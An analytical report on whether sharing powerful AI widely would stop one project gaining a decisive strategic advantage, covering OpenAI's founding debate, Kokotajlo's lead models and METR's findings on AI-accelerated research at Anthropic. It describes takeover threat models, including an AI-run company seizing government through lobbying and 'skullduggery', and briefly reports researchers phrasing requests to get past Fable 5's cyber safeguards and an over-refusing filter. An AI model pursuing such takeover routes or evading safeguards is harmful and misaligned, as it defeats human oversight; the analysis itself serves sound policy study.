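# Would sharing a powerful AI system widely stop one project from gaining a decisive advantage?

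## The proposal, its history and the terms it uses

Some people argue that wide distribution, which means giving many independent parties the use of a powerful AI system, is itself a safeguard. They argue that if enough other parties have AI about as capable as the best there is, no single company, state or coalition can get far enough ahead to dominate everyone else. OpenAI's founders gave this as a reason for starting their organisation in 2015, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, returned to the argument in a 2026 essay. Critics have replied for just as long that nobody should widely share a system powerful enough to need this safeguard.

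A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers get the weights by training the model, which means running it on a large amount of data and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve its outputs. OpenAI (2015), in its founding announcement, described this as designing architectures that shape themselves into many different algorithms depending on the data. Compute is the computing power used to train a model, run it once it is finished, and do experiments for the next one. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time.

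A developer can let other people use a model in two ways. With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's computers and customers send it requests, so the developer can monitor their use and cut them off. With open weights, the developer publishes the numbers that make up the model, and anyone with enough hardware can run it, train it further and keep it permanently. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, but running them on a large scale is expensive, and training a better model is far more expensive. Much of the disagreement about sharing is over which of these costs limits a recipient, meaning anyone who gains the use of a shared system.

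### Three versions of the proposal

People who recommend sharing have had at least three arrangements in mind, and what would count as success differs between them.

The simplest version of the proposal is sharing by the leader, in which the leading project (whichever company, state or coalition has the most advanced systems at the time) lets others use its systems. This works if, at the moment when the leader could otherwise have taken control, the recipients can do enough with what they have to stop it. A hundred million people may use a hosted model without being any obstacle to its owner, who can keep a better model back, run more copies of the shared one than anybody else, or cut off everyone's access. This version also relies on the leader to choose to provide a check on itself.

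Pooling against an outsider is a different arrangement, in which several cooperating developers agree on what to share and on what conditions because somebody outside the group is ahead of them or close behind. Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI risk, has worked through a scenario of this kind. The pool has to leave its members stronger relative to the outsider than they would have been apart, so the outsider must not get hold of the pooled systems. The pool also must not create the dominance it was meant to prevent, either by making the members together able to dominate everyone else or by making one member able to dominate the rest. Members of such a pool want a lead, and they offer the world a promise about how they will behave with it.

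Under open publication, a developer releases the weights to everyone, including the outsider. Leaks are no longer a concern, and no host can withdraw the system later. If the publisher is the leader, everyone else rises to the level of the published model, and the leader keeps only the advantage it has from compute and from whatever it held back. If the publisher is behind, the leader can download the model too and gain anything new in it. So open publication succeeds only if it helps the followers more than the leader, and by enough for the followers to resist. The damage done by the worst recipients also has to be smaller than the danger averted, since nobody can recall weights once they are published.

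### Decisive advantage and the speed of takeoff

The term for this danger, "decisive strategic advantage" (or "decisive advantage" for short), comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It means a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to achieve complete domination of the world, whether or not the holder does so.

The term is harder to apply than to define, even in hindsight. In *Superintelligence 7*, KatjaGrace (2014) opened an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, and readers debated whether the term fit the American monopoly on atomic bombs after 1945. One thought that the United States could have dominated the world by striking Soviet cities while nobody else had the bomb. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more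 cities would probably not have defeated it. KatjaGrace added that a large state might have achieved dominance that way, but that any small group involved would have found it hard.

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the essayist Scott Alexander imagines a country that has nuclear weapons and knows its rival will have them next year. The country can use its advantage now or lose it. Sharing an AI system to shorten one project's lead could create the same incentive, so a lead that is known to end soon is not obviously safer than a long one.

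Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. *Superintelligence 6*, an earlier session of the same reading group, gives Bostrom's categories as minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one. Usage has since changed. The textbook of CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, still puts a fast takeoff at perhaps days or hours, but its slow takeoff might show up as an economy growing by 10 to 30 per cent a year before accelerating further, which is much faster than Bostrom's slow takeoff. The effect of sharing depends on whether other people have time to get hold of a system, learn to use it and act on what they find. This report therefore calls a takeoff fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes years.

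The AI researcher Paul Christiano joined the 2014 discussion and agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. Without such fast changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. If he was right, the proposal faces some difficulty, because the danger is greatest in a fast takeoff, when recipients of the shared system have the least time to respond.

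### OpenAI's founding argument

Elon Musk had invested $5 million in the AI laboratory DeepMind to monitor its work. When Google set out to buy DeepMind at the end of 2013, Musk tried and failed to raise the money to stop the sale (Isaacson, 2023, *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*). He then held a series of dinners on how to counter Google and make AI safer. Sam Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, was thinking along similar lines. On 25 May 2015 he wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he proposed to build the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment, which he described as "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". Both messages are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*,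 a compilation of correspondence released through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts.

At a dinner in Palo Alto, the two men discussed whether the world would be safer with a few AI systems controlled by big corporations or with many independent ones. According to Isaacson, they decided that many would be safer, because competing systems would check one another. Musk wanted something like Linux, the free operating system that no company owns.

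OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit. Its founders wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and should reach people as broadly and evenly as possible, and they planned to publish papers and code and to share any patents. The wording differs between sources. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced a press release with the phrase "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words from the company's website a day later. The announcement on OpenAI's site today doesn't include "safely". Alexander quoted the version without it on 17 December, so if someone removed the word, they did so by then.

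The fullest statement of the reasoning came in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy. Musk told him that the best defence against misuse, the deliberate harm that people might do with AI, was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) takes this remark from Isaacson's biography. Levy asked whether OpenAI would be empowering him if he were Dr. Evil. Altman answered that humanity keeps its villains in check because most people are good and can act together. He thought many AIs were far more likely to stop the occasional bad actor than the world was to cope with one AI vastly more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract that AI if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands.

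Altman was offering one remedy for two different dangers, someone who uses an AI to do harm and a single dominant AI. Besides the decency of most people, the remedy assumes three things. The first is that the AIs people have are roughly equal. Greg Brockman, another founder, made that explicit in March 2016 in reply to a magazine's fact checker. He wrote that many agents "with about the same capabilities" could keep any one bad actor in check, though he added that he would not claim to have all the answers. The second assumption is that defending is not much harder than attacking when both sides have the same tools. The third is that people who have an AI can control it.

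### Alexander's objection

Alexander (2015) challenged that last assumption in *Should AI Be Open?*, which opens with a parable. Some far-sighted people in the 1920s fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb, so they invent a type that anyone can build from car parts and post the instructions to every household. This prevents a monopoly, but any builder who makes a mistake will blow up half the planet.

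In his model of AI development, Dr. Good, who will test a system until he is confident it is safe, races Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Skipping the tests is quicker, so Dr. Amoral wins if they are otherwise evenly matched. The hope had been that the ablest researchers would see the stakes and join Dr. Good, giving him an advantage. But if Dr. Good publishes his system while he is still testing it, Dr. Amoral downloads it and switches it on.

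The case for secrecy depends on the careful team leading by more time than its testing takes. Suppose, as an invented example, that the careful team has a complete design today and needs two years to test it, while a careless team is three years from having its own design and won't test it. If the careful team keeps its work secret, it finishes a year ahead. If it publishes, the careless team can start the system as soon as it finds a computer. But if the careful team's lead is only one year, the careless team finishes a year before the tests are done, even with secrecy. Alexander partly admits this problem at the end of the essay, where he reports that several careless teams were rushing ahead and that he could not see how a careful one would keep pace.

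His argument has two further conditions. The first is a fast takeoff (he writes "hard takeoff"), which he supports mainly by an analogy with evolution. By his reckoning, it took some twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears but only tens of thousands to get from spears to nuclear weapons, so a small step in underlying intelligence may produce an enormous increase in power. The analogy is suggestive at best, and he refers readers to Bostrom for the proper case. The second condition is that AI is hard to control, so a system that behaved well in tests at a low level of intelligence might not behave well after its intelligence rose rapidly. In the copy that the Future of Life Institute published, he says he believes both conditions hold. In the version on his own blog, Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?*, he instead asks what happens if progress is not slow and control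 is not easy.

Alexander grants that the founders' plan makes the most sense if progress is slow and control is easy, because there would then be many AIs of about the same level and the worry would be who controls them. But he doesn't think the plan would achieve much even then. Governments can break up a company that grows too powerful, as they threatened to do with Microsoft. An AI user could overpower a government only by gaining power too quickly for it to react, which would be a fast takeoff. If the AI stayed obedient throughout such a takeoff, Dr. Evil would be a real problem, but Alexander sees that as a reason not to give him the research.

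Alexander's case against openness is strong if controlling AI is the main problem, but much weaker if control turns out to be manageable. It does not show that a single project could not take over, which is the point that matters most to people who fear a decisive advantage. He argues that rule by one company would be bad but extinction would be incomparably worse, and that OpenAI was accepting more of the larger risk to reduce the smaller one. Someone who thinks AI will probably stay controllable, and that its owners may not be benign, will weigh the two risks the other way. Alexander also leaves Altman's reply about the many restraining the few largely unanswered, because he thinks a superintelligence under anyone's control would already be an unexpectedly good result.

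A later critique, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, extended the worry from finished systems to ordinary research. It argued that openly published results help institutions that care less about safety, and that OpenAI's mere existence made an arms race with DeepMind more likely.

### Sutskever's email

On 2 January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is blacked out in the released emails, warned Musk that open-sourcing AI was not a panacea and might increase the danger. The message linked to Alexander's essay. Musk forwarded it to Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, and Sutskever replied within the hour.

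As he stated the objection, the danger would come from a hard takeoff in a world where safe AI takes more work than unsafe AI. If OpenAI had open-sourced everything, an unscrupulous person with vast amounts of hardware could then easily build the unsafe kind. He wrote that it would make sense for OpenAI to start being less open as AI came closer. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", though sharing everything was still the right strategy for recruitment in the short and possibly the medium term. Musk replied only "Yup" five minutes later.

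The exchange became famous eight years later, during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Fortune (2024) quoted his complaint that the company had become a closed-source subsidiary of Microsoft in all but name. OpenAI (2024) published the email on 5 March to show that Musk had agreed to less openness long before. The main text of that post left out the sentence about a hard takeoff, which came just before the quoted passage, and the remark on recruitment, which came just after it. Willison (2024) quoted both a day later. The omitted parts show that Sutskever was describing what would follow from a fast takeoff, not predicting one, and that by his own account some of the early openness was a way of hiring people.

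The founders' private plans for sharing their technology were already conditional before Alexander's essay appeared, although their public statements were more sweeping. Altman wrote in June 2015 that there would be a continuing conversation about what to open-source and what not to. On 20 November, three weeks before the launch, he planned for the bylaws to require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity.

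Of the three versions, Sutskever was moving from open publication towards sharing by the leader. In 2024 OpenAI still described its mission as broad access and pointed to a free product with hundreds of millions of users. That may be a good way to spread the benefits of AI, but the old argument about power does not apply to it. Brockman's argument relied on agents keeping one another in check because they had about the same capabilities. Customers are not in that position, because they reach the system through its owner's computers and only for as long as the owner allows.

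Other people had also begun to distinguish between kinds of openness. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) treated openness about papers, data, source code and strategic plans as separate decisions, and drew on a paper by Bostrom about the strategic effects of openness.

### What Alexander had left out

Alexander came back to the subject in August 2026, a month after several of Silicon Valley's biggest companies had signed an open letter in favour of open weights. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he says he is neutral. He doubts that open weights will last, but sees no reason to spend effort on banning them now. In a note at the end, he explains why he was much more alarmed a decade earlier. He and the other critics of OpenAI's plan did not yet know about compute, training or scaling, and they assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak. Anyone with an open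 model could then have been a frontier laboratory. In fact, he writes, people can use an open model but not improve it.

The old essay pays little attention to hardware. It assumes that Dr. Amoral already has a supercomputer to run the plans he downloads. It also has human-level AI become superintelligence by adding another zero to the number of simulated neurons, without accounting for the extra hardware this would require. Sutskever did mention hardware in his email, but he too thought it secondary. In February 2016 he told Musk that massive clusters were well worth getting but played a less important role than powerful ideas. OpenAI dates its change of mind to early 2017, when its leaders began to calculate how much compute a human-level system might need and concluded that they would have to find billions of dollars a year.

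Compute changes the objection because a published model has a fixed level of capability. Going beyond that level takes further training in large data centres, which most recipients don't have. The careless builder in the 2015 objection could go straight from a download to a runaway superintelligence, but in 2026 the same builder would have a slightly outdated model that takes a lot of electricity to run.

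This reassurance has limits. "Not improve upon it" is too strong, since Alexander says in the same essay that anyone can retrain an open model to hack all day long, though recipients mostly can't raise its general ability to the next frontier. More important, the barrier holds back people without compute but does little against a rival company or state with its own data centres. Sutskever's worry in 2016 was about someone unscrupulous who had the hardware, and open publication would give that party the weights too. The distinction between using a model and improving it would also become less clear if models became good enough to do AI research themselves, although that research would still need compute.

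The same fact counts against the founders' hopes, because if a recipient has too little compute to become a frontier laboratory, it also has too little to match one. Publishing the weights gives everyone a model that the leader may already have surpassed, and the leader keeps all its data centres.

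## Measuring the lead and judging when it would be decisive

Bostrom judges whether a lead would be decisive by comparing it with the length of the takeoff. If the leading project finishes its takeoff before any other project starts, it will for a time be the only one with AI far beyond human level. If the takeoff lasts longer than the lead, several projects will be going through it at once. In the historical examples from his chapter, which KatjaGrace summarised for the reading group, the leaders were a few months to a few years ahead. A lead of that length would outlast a takeoff of weeks but not one of decades.

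If growth keeps accelerating during the takeoff, a project that starts slightly late can still be far weaker when the leader finishes, even if their takeoffs overlap. Bostrom also expected the gap to depend on how quickly ideas spread, whether governments regulate the leader or seize its winnings, and how easily a project that is well ahead can stay there.

In the same discussion, Christiano considered size rather than time. He argued that a small group with better technology would still do research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the technology made up for the group's size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. A reader objected that a project could steal what it needed, or dominate only the part of the world that matters, such as the armies. Christiano thought governments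 were more likely to confiscate a rich firm's assets than to let it take everyone else's. He gave more weight to the possibility of a sudden change in which resources matter. If AI research capacity abruptly became most of what counts, a company could go from having 0.01 per cent of the world's resources to having 90 per cent.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave the length of the takeoff out altogether. In their model, one AI system finishes its takeoff first and prepares an attack that would permanently disempower its rivals. A second system arrives later and prepares a defence. The first system ends up alone if

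attack time < lag + defence time.

Both systems take equally long to take off, so the length of the takeoff cancels out. If the lag is about 60 days, an attack takes about 6 days and a defence about 3, the first system is almost certain to win. If the lag is 15 days and an attack takes 30, its chance falls to about 0.3 per cent. A lag of some months is therefore decisive if an attack takes days, but makes very little difference if an attack takes years. Nobody has data on how long it would take to disarm every other power on Earth. The speed of takeoff still matters indirectly, because a system that is more advanced when it finishes its takeoff will need less time to attack or defend.

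### Kokotajlo's case for a modest lead

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project could gain a decisive advantage even in a slow takeoff, which looks fairly safe from that danger on Bostrom's test. He was answering a view, often credited to Christiano, that AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed. On this view, progress would be continuous, and many projects would share in it by trading and stealing technology. Some rivals would always be only slightly weaker than the leader, and coalitions would form against it.

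Kokotajlo accepted the speed and asked how long a decisive lead would then have to be. He started from a lead of thirty years, because he thought the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the entire world of 1910, and that several times in the past 300 years the strongest state could have taken over the world as it had been thirty years earlier. If everything happens ten to a hundred times faster, the equivalent lead is between a little under four months and three years, which is common in technology.

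Kokotajlo used a model to explain how a project could keep a lead for several years. In the model, projects discover ideas, choose whether to publish or hoard them, and work faster the more ideas they have. Everyone has the public ideas, so the project with the biggest hoard pulls ahead of each rival, even though the rest of the world discovers more in total. The leader could lose its hoard through theft or have to sell it to raise money. Kokotajlo didn't expect spying to speed up as much as research, since human spies still have to rise through an organisation's ranks. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. As for money, DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year, and its parent company kept funding it. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project would become able to gain a decisive advantage.

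Several commenters objected to this measure. One argued that the German army of 1939 would have run out of petrol in 1910, because Europe then couldn't have supplied enough fuel and steel to keep it moving. The same commenter cited Afghanistan, where the United States had roughly the technological lead that Kokotajlo described but still suffered a political defeat. Another objected that the thirty-year figure was for countries that already made up a good part of the world. A project spending a billion dollars a year is about one hundred-thousandth of the world economy, so it would have to double about seventeen times to match the whole. Kokotajlo answered that Cortés landed in Mexico with less than that share of the region's income and ruled it three years later. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks size alone decides the outcome, though epidemics and a great many local allies also helped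 Cortés.

Christiano objected on economic grounds. He agreed that a major power might pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up, but he doubted that a company could do it. A company that refuses to sell its inventions has less money than its competitors for computers and further research, so hoarding should make it fall behind. Another commenter pointed out that a company can sell the use of an invention without revealing how it works, as Google does with search. AI companies can now do the same by selling hosted access to their models, so a leader can earn revenue from its ideas while keeping them secret.

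### The mistake he found

Kokotajlo withdrew his argument in early 2021. He explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, and that as far as he could tell, none of his critics had noticed the mistake.

He imagines two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This is what happens if every project has to make all its own discoveries. But most of a project's progress may come from work that is open to everyone. If 90 per cent of the first car's acceleration came from a wind that pushed both cars equally, the distance would grow only slightly and the gap in seconds would shrink sharply. Keeping a three-year lead through a slow takeoff would then be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a thirty-year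 one during the twentieth century.

KatjaGrace made a similar point in 2014, noting that until a project does most of the work of improving its own system, the improvements come mainly from the rest of the world, which must therefore be improving about as fast as the project.

One reader of the review insisted that the original post still held, since a decisive advantage in a slow takeoff remained possible. Kokotajlo agreed that it was possible, but said his corrected argument supported nearly the opposite conclusion. He made an exception for a single corporation doing about 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, which he thought would probably be enough for a decisive advantage. He also still expected such an advantage to be more likely with AI than in earlier periods of rapid change, because theft and leaks would not speed up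 as much as the technology.

Another reader asked whether the power to dominate would depend on the lead in ideas anyway. Kokotajlo said "Maybe" and admitted that his model was "a bit janky". The question matters more than his answer suggests, because he had assumed that the lead time needed for dominance shrinks in proportion as progress gets faster. If so, a lag in months has to be converted into the amount of progress made in that time before anyone can judge it.

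### Converting months into a multiple

Suppose capability doubles every *D* months and the follower is *L* months behind. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

2^(*L*/*D*).

A follower four months behind has half the leader's capability if capability doubles every four months, but one-sixteenth if it doubles every month.

Kokotajlo's correction determines which of these numbers will change. In an invented example, a follower is four months behind and capability doubles every four months. Progress then speeds up until capability doubles every month. Some of the extra progress reaches both developers at once, and the follower has to reproduce the rest on its own, four months after the leader. Once the new pace has settled, the results are as follows.

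| Share of the extra progress that reaches both at once | Leader's advantage | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 times | 4 months |
| 90 per cent | about 2.5 times | about 1.3 months |
| All | 2 times | 1 month |

A faster field therefore doesn't by itself make the leader more dominant. The leader's advantage grows to the extent that it makes the extra progress privately. A shrinking time lag can also be falsely reassuring. In the middle row of the table, the follower has closed two-thirds of the gap in time but is slightly further behind in capability than when it started.

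### Why a ratio on a benchmark is not a ratio of power

These multiples describe only the quantity being measured. A common choice is the length of the tasks a model can complete, in the time they would take a skilled person. A model that can finish tasks sixteen times as long is not sixteen times as useful for taking over the world. It may be useless for that, or it may have just gained the one ability that was missing. Other measures combine many benchmarks into a single score on a scale with no natural zero, so the ratio of two scores is meaningless.

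Power also depends on how many copies of a model its owner can run. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post compared AI to battleships, where a better design gave a country only a brief advantage. Once a new type of ship appeared, every country with enough shipyards switched to it, and they competed on equal terms again. The commenter expected lasting gaps to come from infrastructure, which in AI would mostly mean data centres.

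KatjaGrace argued that the copies of one AI system might together be more capable than the rest of humanity and still give nobody a decisive advantage, because different people control different copies. Benchmark scores don't measure who controls the copies.

A cruder measure, the AI's resources relative to world output, avoids some of these problems. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's review, one participant suggested that an AI with resources equivalent to more than half of the world's output could probably win by military force alone. That puts an upper limit on the advantage an attacker needs. Nobody could find a convincing lower limit, since small groups have taken over large empires several times in history.

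### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure a lag as the time between the best model reaching a level of performance and a follower matching it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the lag of open-weight models at about four months. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, puts it at four to seven months on cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software.

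A lag of four to seven months would be a factor of 2 to about 3.4 if the doubling time were four months, and a factor of 16 to 128 if it were one month. Four months is also close to the bottom of the range that Kokotajlo thought might be decisive, but that lower end assumes a world moving a hundred times faster than the Industrial Revolution. Today's lag would be decisive in that world only if it stayed at four months while everything else sped up, an assumption he later gave up.

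The lag of open-weight models shows how far behind the leader a member of the public with enough hardware would be. It doesn't show the leader's margin over the second-best company, which could be much smaller. If different companies keep taking first place, none of them has held a lead for long, however far behind the open models are. Benchmarks can also understate a follower's lag, because developers can train a model to do well on well-known tests without making it equally good at other work.

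### What developers have not released

Public comparisons date a model from its release, but its developer may have been using it for some time by then. The best evidence on this comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It let METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, examine its internal data for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the data covered three unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October.

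By that account, Anthropic had kept Model 2 to itself for at least three months when METR reported on 5 November. If a follower is four months behind the public models and the leader's private models are three months ahead of them, the true lag is seven months. At a four-month doubling time, that raises the factor from 2 to 3.4. This calculation probably overstates the lag, since followers have unreleased models too, and a developer may hold back a model because it is hardly better than the one already on sale.

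Private models also affect the measured trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi grants that public models alone could show a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and no general increase in the pace. That reading is hard to sustain once internal models are included. Anthropic's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model gave an estimated 1.7-fold acceleration, and METR's figure rose to 1.9 when it included newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either number.

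Developers also use their models more heavily than customers do. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, put the difference in compute at about 10,000 times. This is a rough estimate, but developers would still use far more compute than customers if it were a hundred times too high.

### AI that speeds up AI research

A lead would widen if the leading project's AI helped it to build the next system faster than its rivals could build theirs. Anthropic keeps an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. In September 2026 it reported that this share had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the index is better evidence that the share rose than of exactly how much it rose.

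METR had more evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It saw benchmark scores, training compute and staffing data, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

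METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI assistance. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have been working at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. People still directed the research and used the models mainly as assistants, though METR saw signs that the models would soon contribute more on their own.

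The more dramatic numbers are weaker evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the latest internal model made them about twelve times as productive, but Infobae notes that METR treated the answers as very weak evidence. Employees had put little effort into their answers, and a faster worker doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

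Even the figure of two is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), and it falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. The lower figure may mean that Anthropic is pulling away from the others, or that other laboratories were progressing faster before October 2025 and Anthropic has partly been catching up. METR itself warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

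Outsiders can't settle these questions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster, according to a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He may well be right that publishing them would increase the danger. But withholding them is also hoarding in the sense of Kokotajlo's model, where an idea adds to the leader's advantage if only the leader has it but not if it is public.

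The effect of the acceleration on the lead depends on whether other developers speed up too. Suppose a follower is four months behind and the leader doubles its pace. If the follower keeps to the old pace, then after a year it will need another sixteen months to get to where the leader is by then. If the follower also doubles its pace and gets new ideas at the same time as the leader, the lag falls to two months. METR assessed only one company, so its assessment doesn't show which case applies. OpenAI says it too is making strong progress towards an AI researcher, which it hopes to have by March 2028.

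Feedback could shorten the doubling times. Better AI speeds up the search for improvements, but developers find the easy ones first, so each is harder to find than the last. If each doubling of capability speeds up research by more than it raises the difficulty of the next doubling, the doubling times shrink. Otherwise they lengthen, unless the developer adds more compute or people.

In an invented example of the shrinking case, the first doubling takes four months, and each later one takes 20 per cent less time than the one before. The follower starts the same sequence four months after the leader. When the leader completes its first doubling, it is ahead by a factor of 2. Almost sixteen months after the leader started, it has completed seven doublings and the follower four, so it is ahead by a factor of 8. Using the latest doubling time in the formula would give about 14, because the formula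 assumes that the doubling time has been steady for the whole lag. When progress is accelerating, one has to count the doublings that the follower still has to make to catch up with the leader's current level.

METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress at Anthropic over the next twelve months. It wasn't confident, since its view had changed several times as it got more information. Even without a bottleneck, the feedback may not be strong enough to sustain itself. When a company's pace has doubled once, one year of data can't show whether it will double again or settle at the new level.

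### Signs that a lead is becoming decisive

The most useful warning would be a lag that stays the same in months while doubling times get shorter. As the table above shows, this would imply that the leader is making the extra progress privately and the follower has to repeat it. Detecting this requires testing both projects' models, including those kept for internal use, on the same tasks. A lag that grows in months while progress speeds up would be even worse.

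A related sign is the leader's share of important research. Kokotajlo's figure of 30 per cent in one corporation was a guess, and nobody publishes a measurement to compare with it. But a company is moving towards a share that large if it no longer gains much from published work, holds its best models back for longer and uses them to produce the next ones. It is also doing so if it stays in first place through several generations of models after a period in which companies took turns leading.

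To be decisive, a lead in capability must also give the leader power over other people. Signs of this would include a growing share of the world's compute and income, and evidence that the leader could carry out an attack before its rivals could catch up and defend themselves. An observer who watched only for weapons would miss the route Kokotajlo imagined, in which a company takes over the US government through lobbying and activism enhanced by its technology, "and maybe some skullduggery", rather than through war. He thought the company's own AI would probably have taken control of the company by then.

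The holder of a decisive advantage might not recognise it either. One commenter on Kokotajlo's original post expected several AI systems to have such an advantage at different times and not use it, because none could be sure it had one. Outsiders would know less. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, even in public models.

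The public also learns late about progress inside the companies. In a document released in August, Anthropic said that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public learned this in November, nearly four months after mid-July, a delay about as long as the lag of open-weight models.

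## Choosing what to share and calculating whether the lead shrinks

A developer can share hosted access to a model, the model's weights, the methods used to train it, or compute. Access and weights immediately increase what recipients can do, but methods and compute matter more to whether the lead stays short because they change how fast recipients can improve afterwards.

| What the developer shares | What recipients can do | Can the developer withdraw it? | Does an outsider gain? |
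|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Use the model, and sometimes retrain a version that stays on the host's computers | Yes, at once | Yes, through resold accounts or by training on the outputs |
| Weights | Run, alter and keep the model, and use it in research on a successor | No | Yes, if the developer publishes them and the outsider has the hardware |
| Training methods | Train a better model, if they have the compute | No, though methods go out of date | Yes if published, and otherwise more slowly, as staff change jobs |
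| Compute | Train and run models of their own | Yes, unless the developer hands over the machines | Only if a recipient passes it on |

### Hosted access and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Customers with hosted access use the host's compute as well as its model, so the host can decide how much work they do. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the host can also charge them and install safeguards against misuse. It can also stop serving them, as Anthropic did in June 2026, three days after a launch.

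On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive work. On 12 June the company cut off every user of both versions.

The cause was an order from the US government, which *Fable's Return and Fallout* attributes to the Department of Commerce. Willison (2026) reproduced a notice in which Anthropic said that the department had lifted the order. The order applied export controls to both models, so Anthropic had to keep them from foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

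The government had acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way of phrasing requests that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified a number of software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit one of them. Anthropic says it later found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the matter, though an outsider could check the claim about weaker models. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and public access returned the next day, with a temporary cap on how much of their weekly allowance subscribers could use on Fable 5.

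The interruption lasted nineteen days. A recipient that depended on Fable 5 for its defence would have been without it for far longer than the attack in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, which disempowers every rival in about six days. This would have happened even though the host did not want to cut anyone off. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as an escalation in the American use of export controls. A government that wants to protect its country's lead could use the same power to cut off recipients deliberately.

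Even while the service was running, the public could not use all of the model's capabilities. When the filters block a request to Fable 5, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. The filters cover much of the cyber work that would matter in a conflict between AI developers, and Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well.

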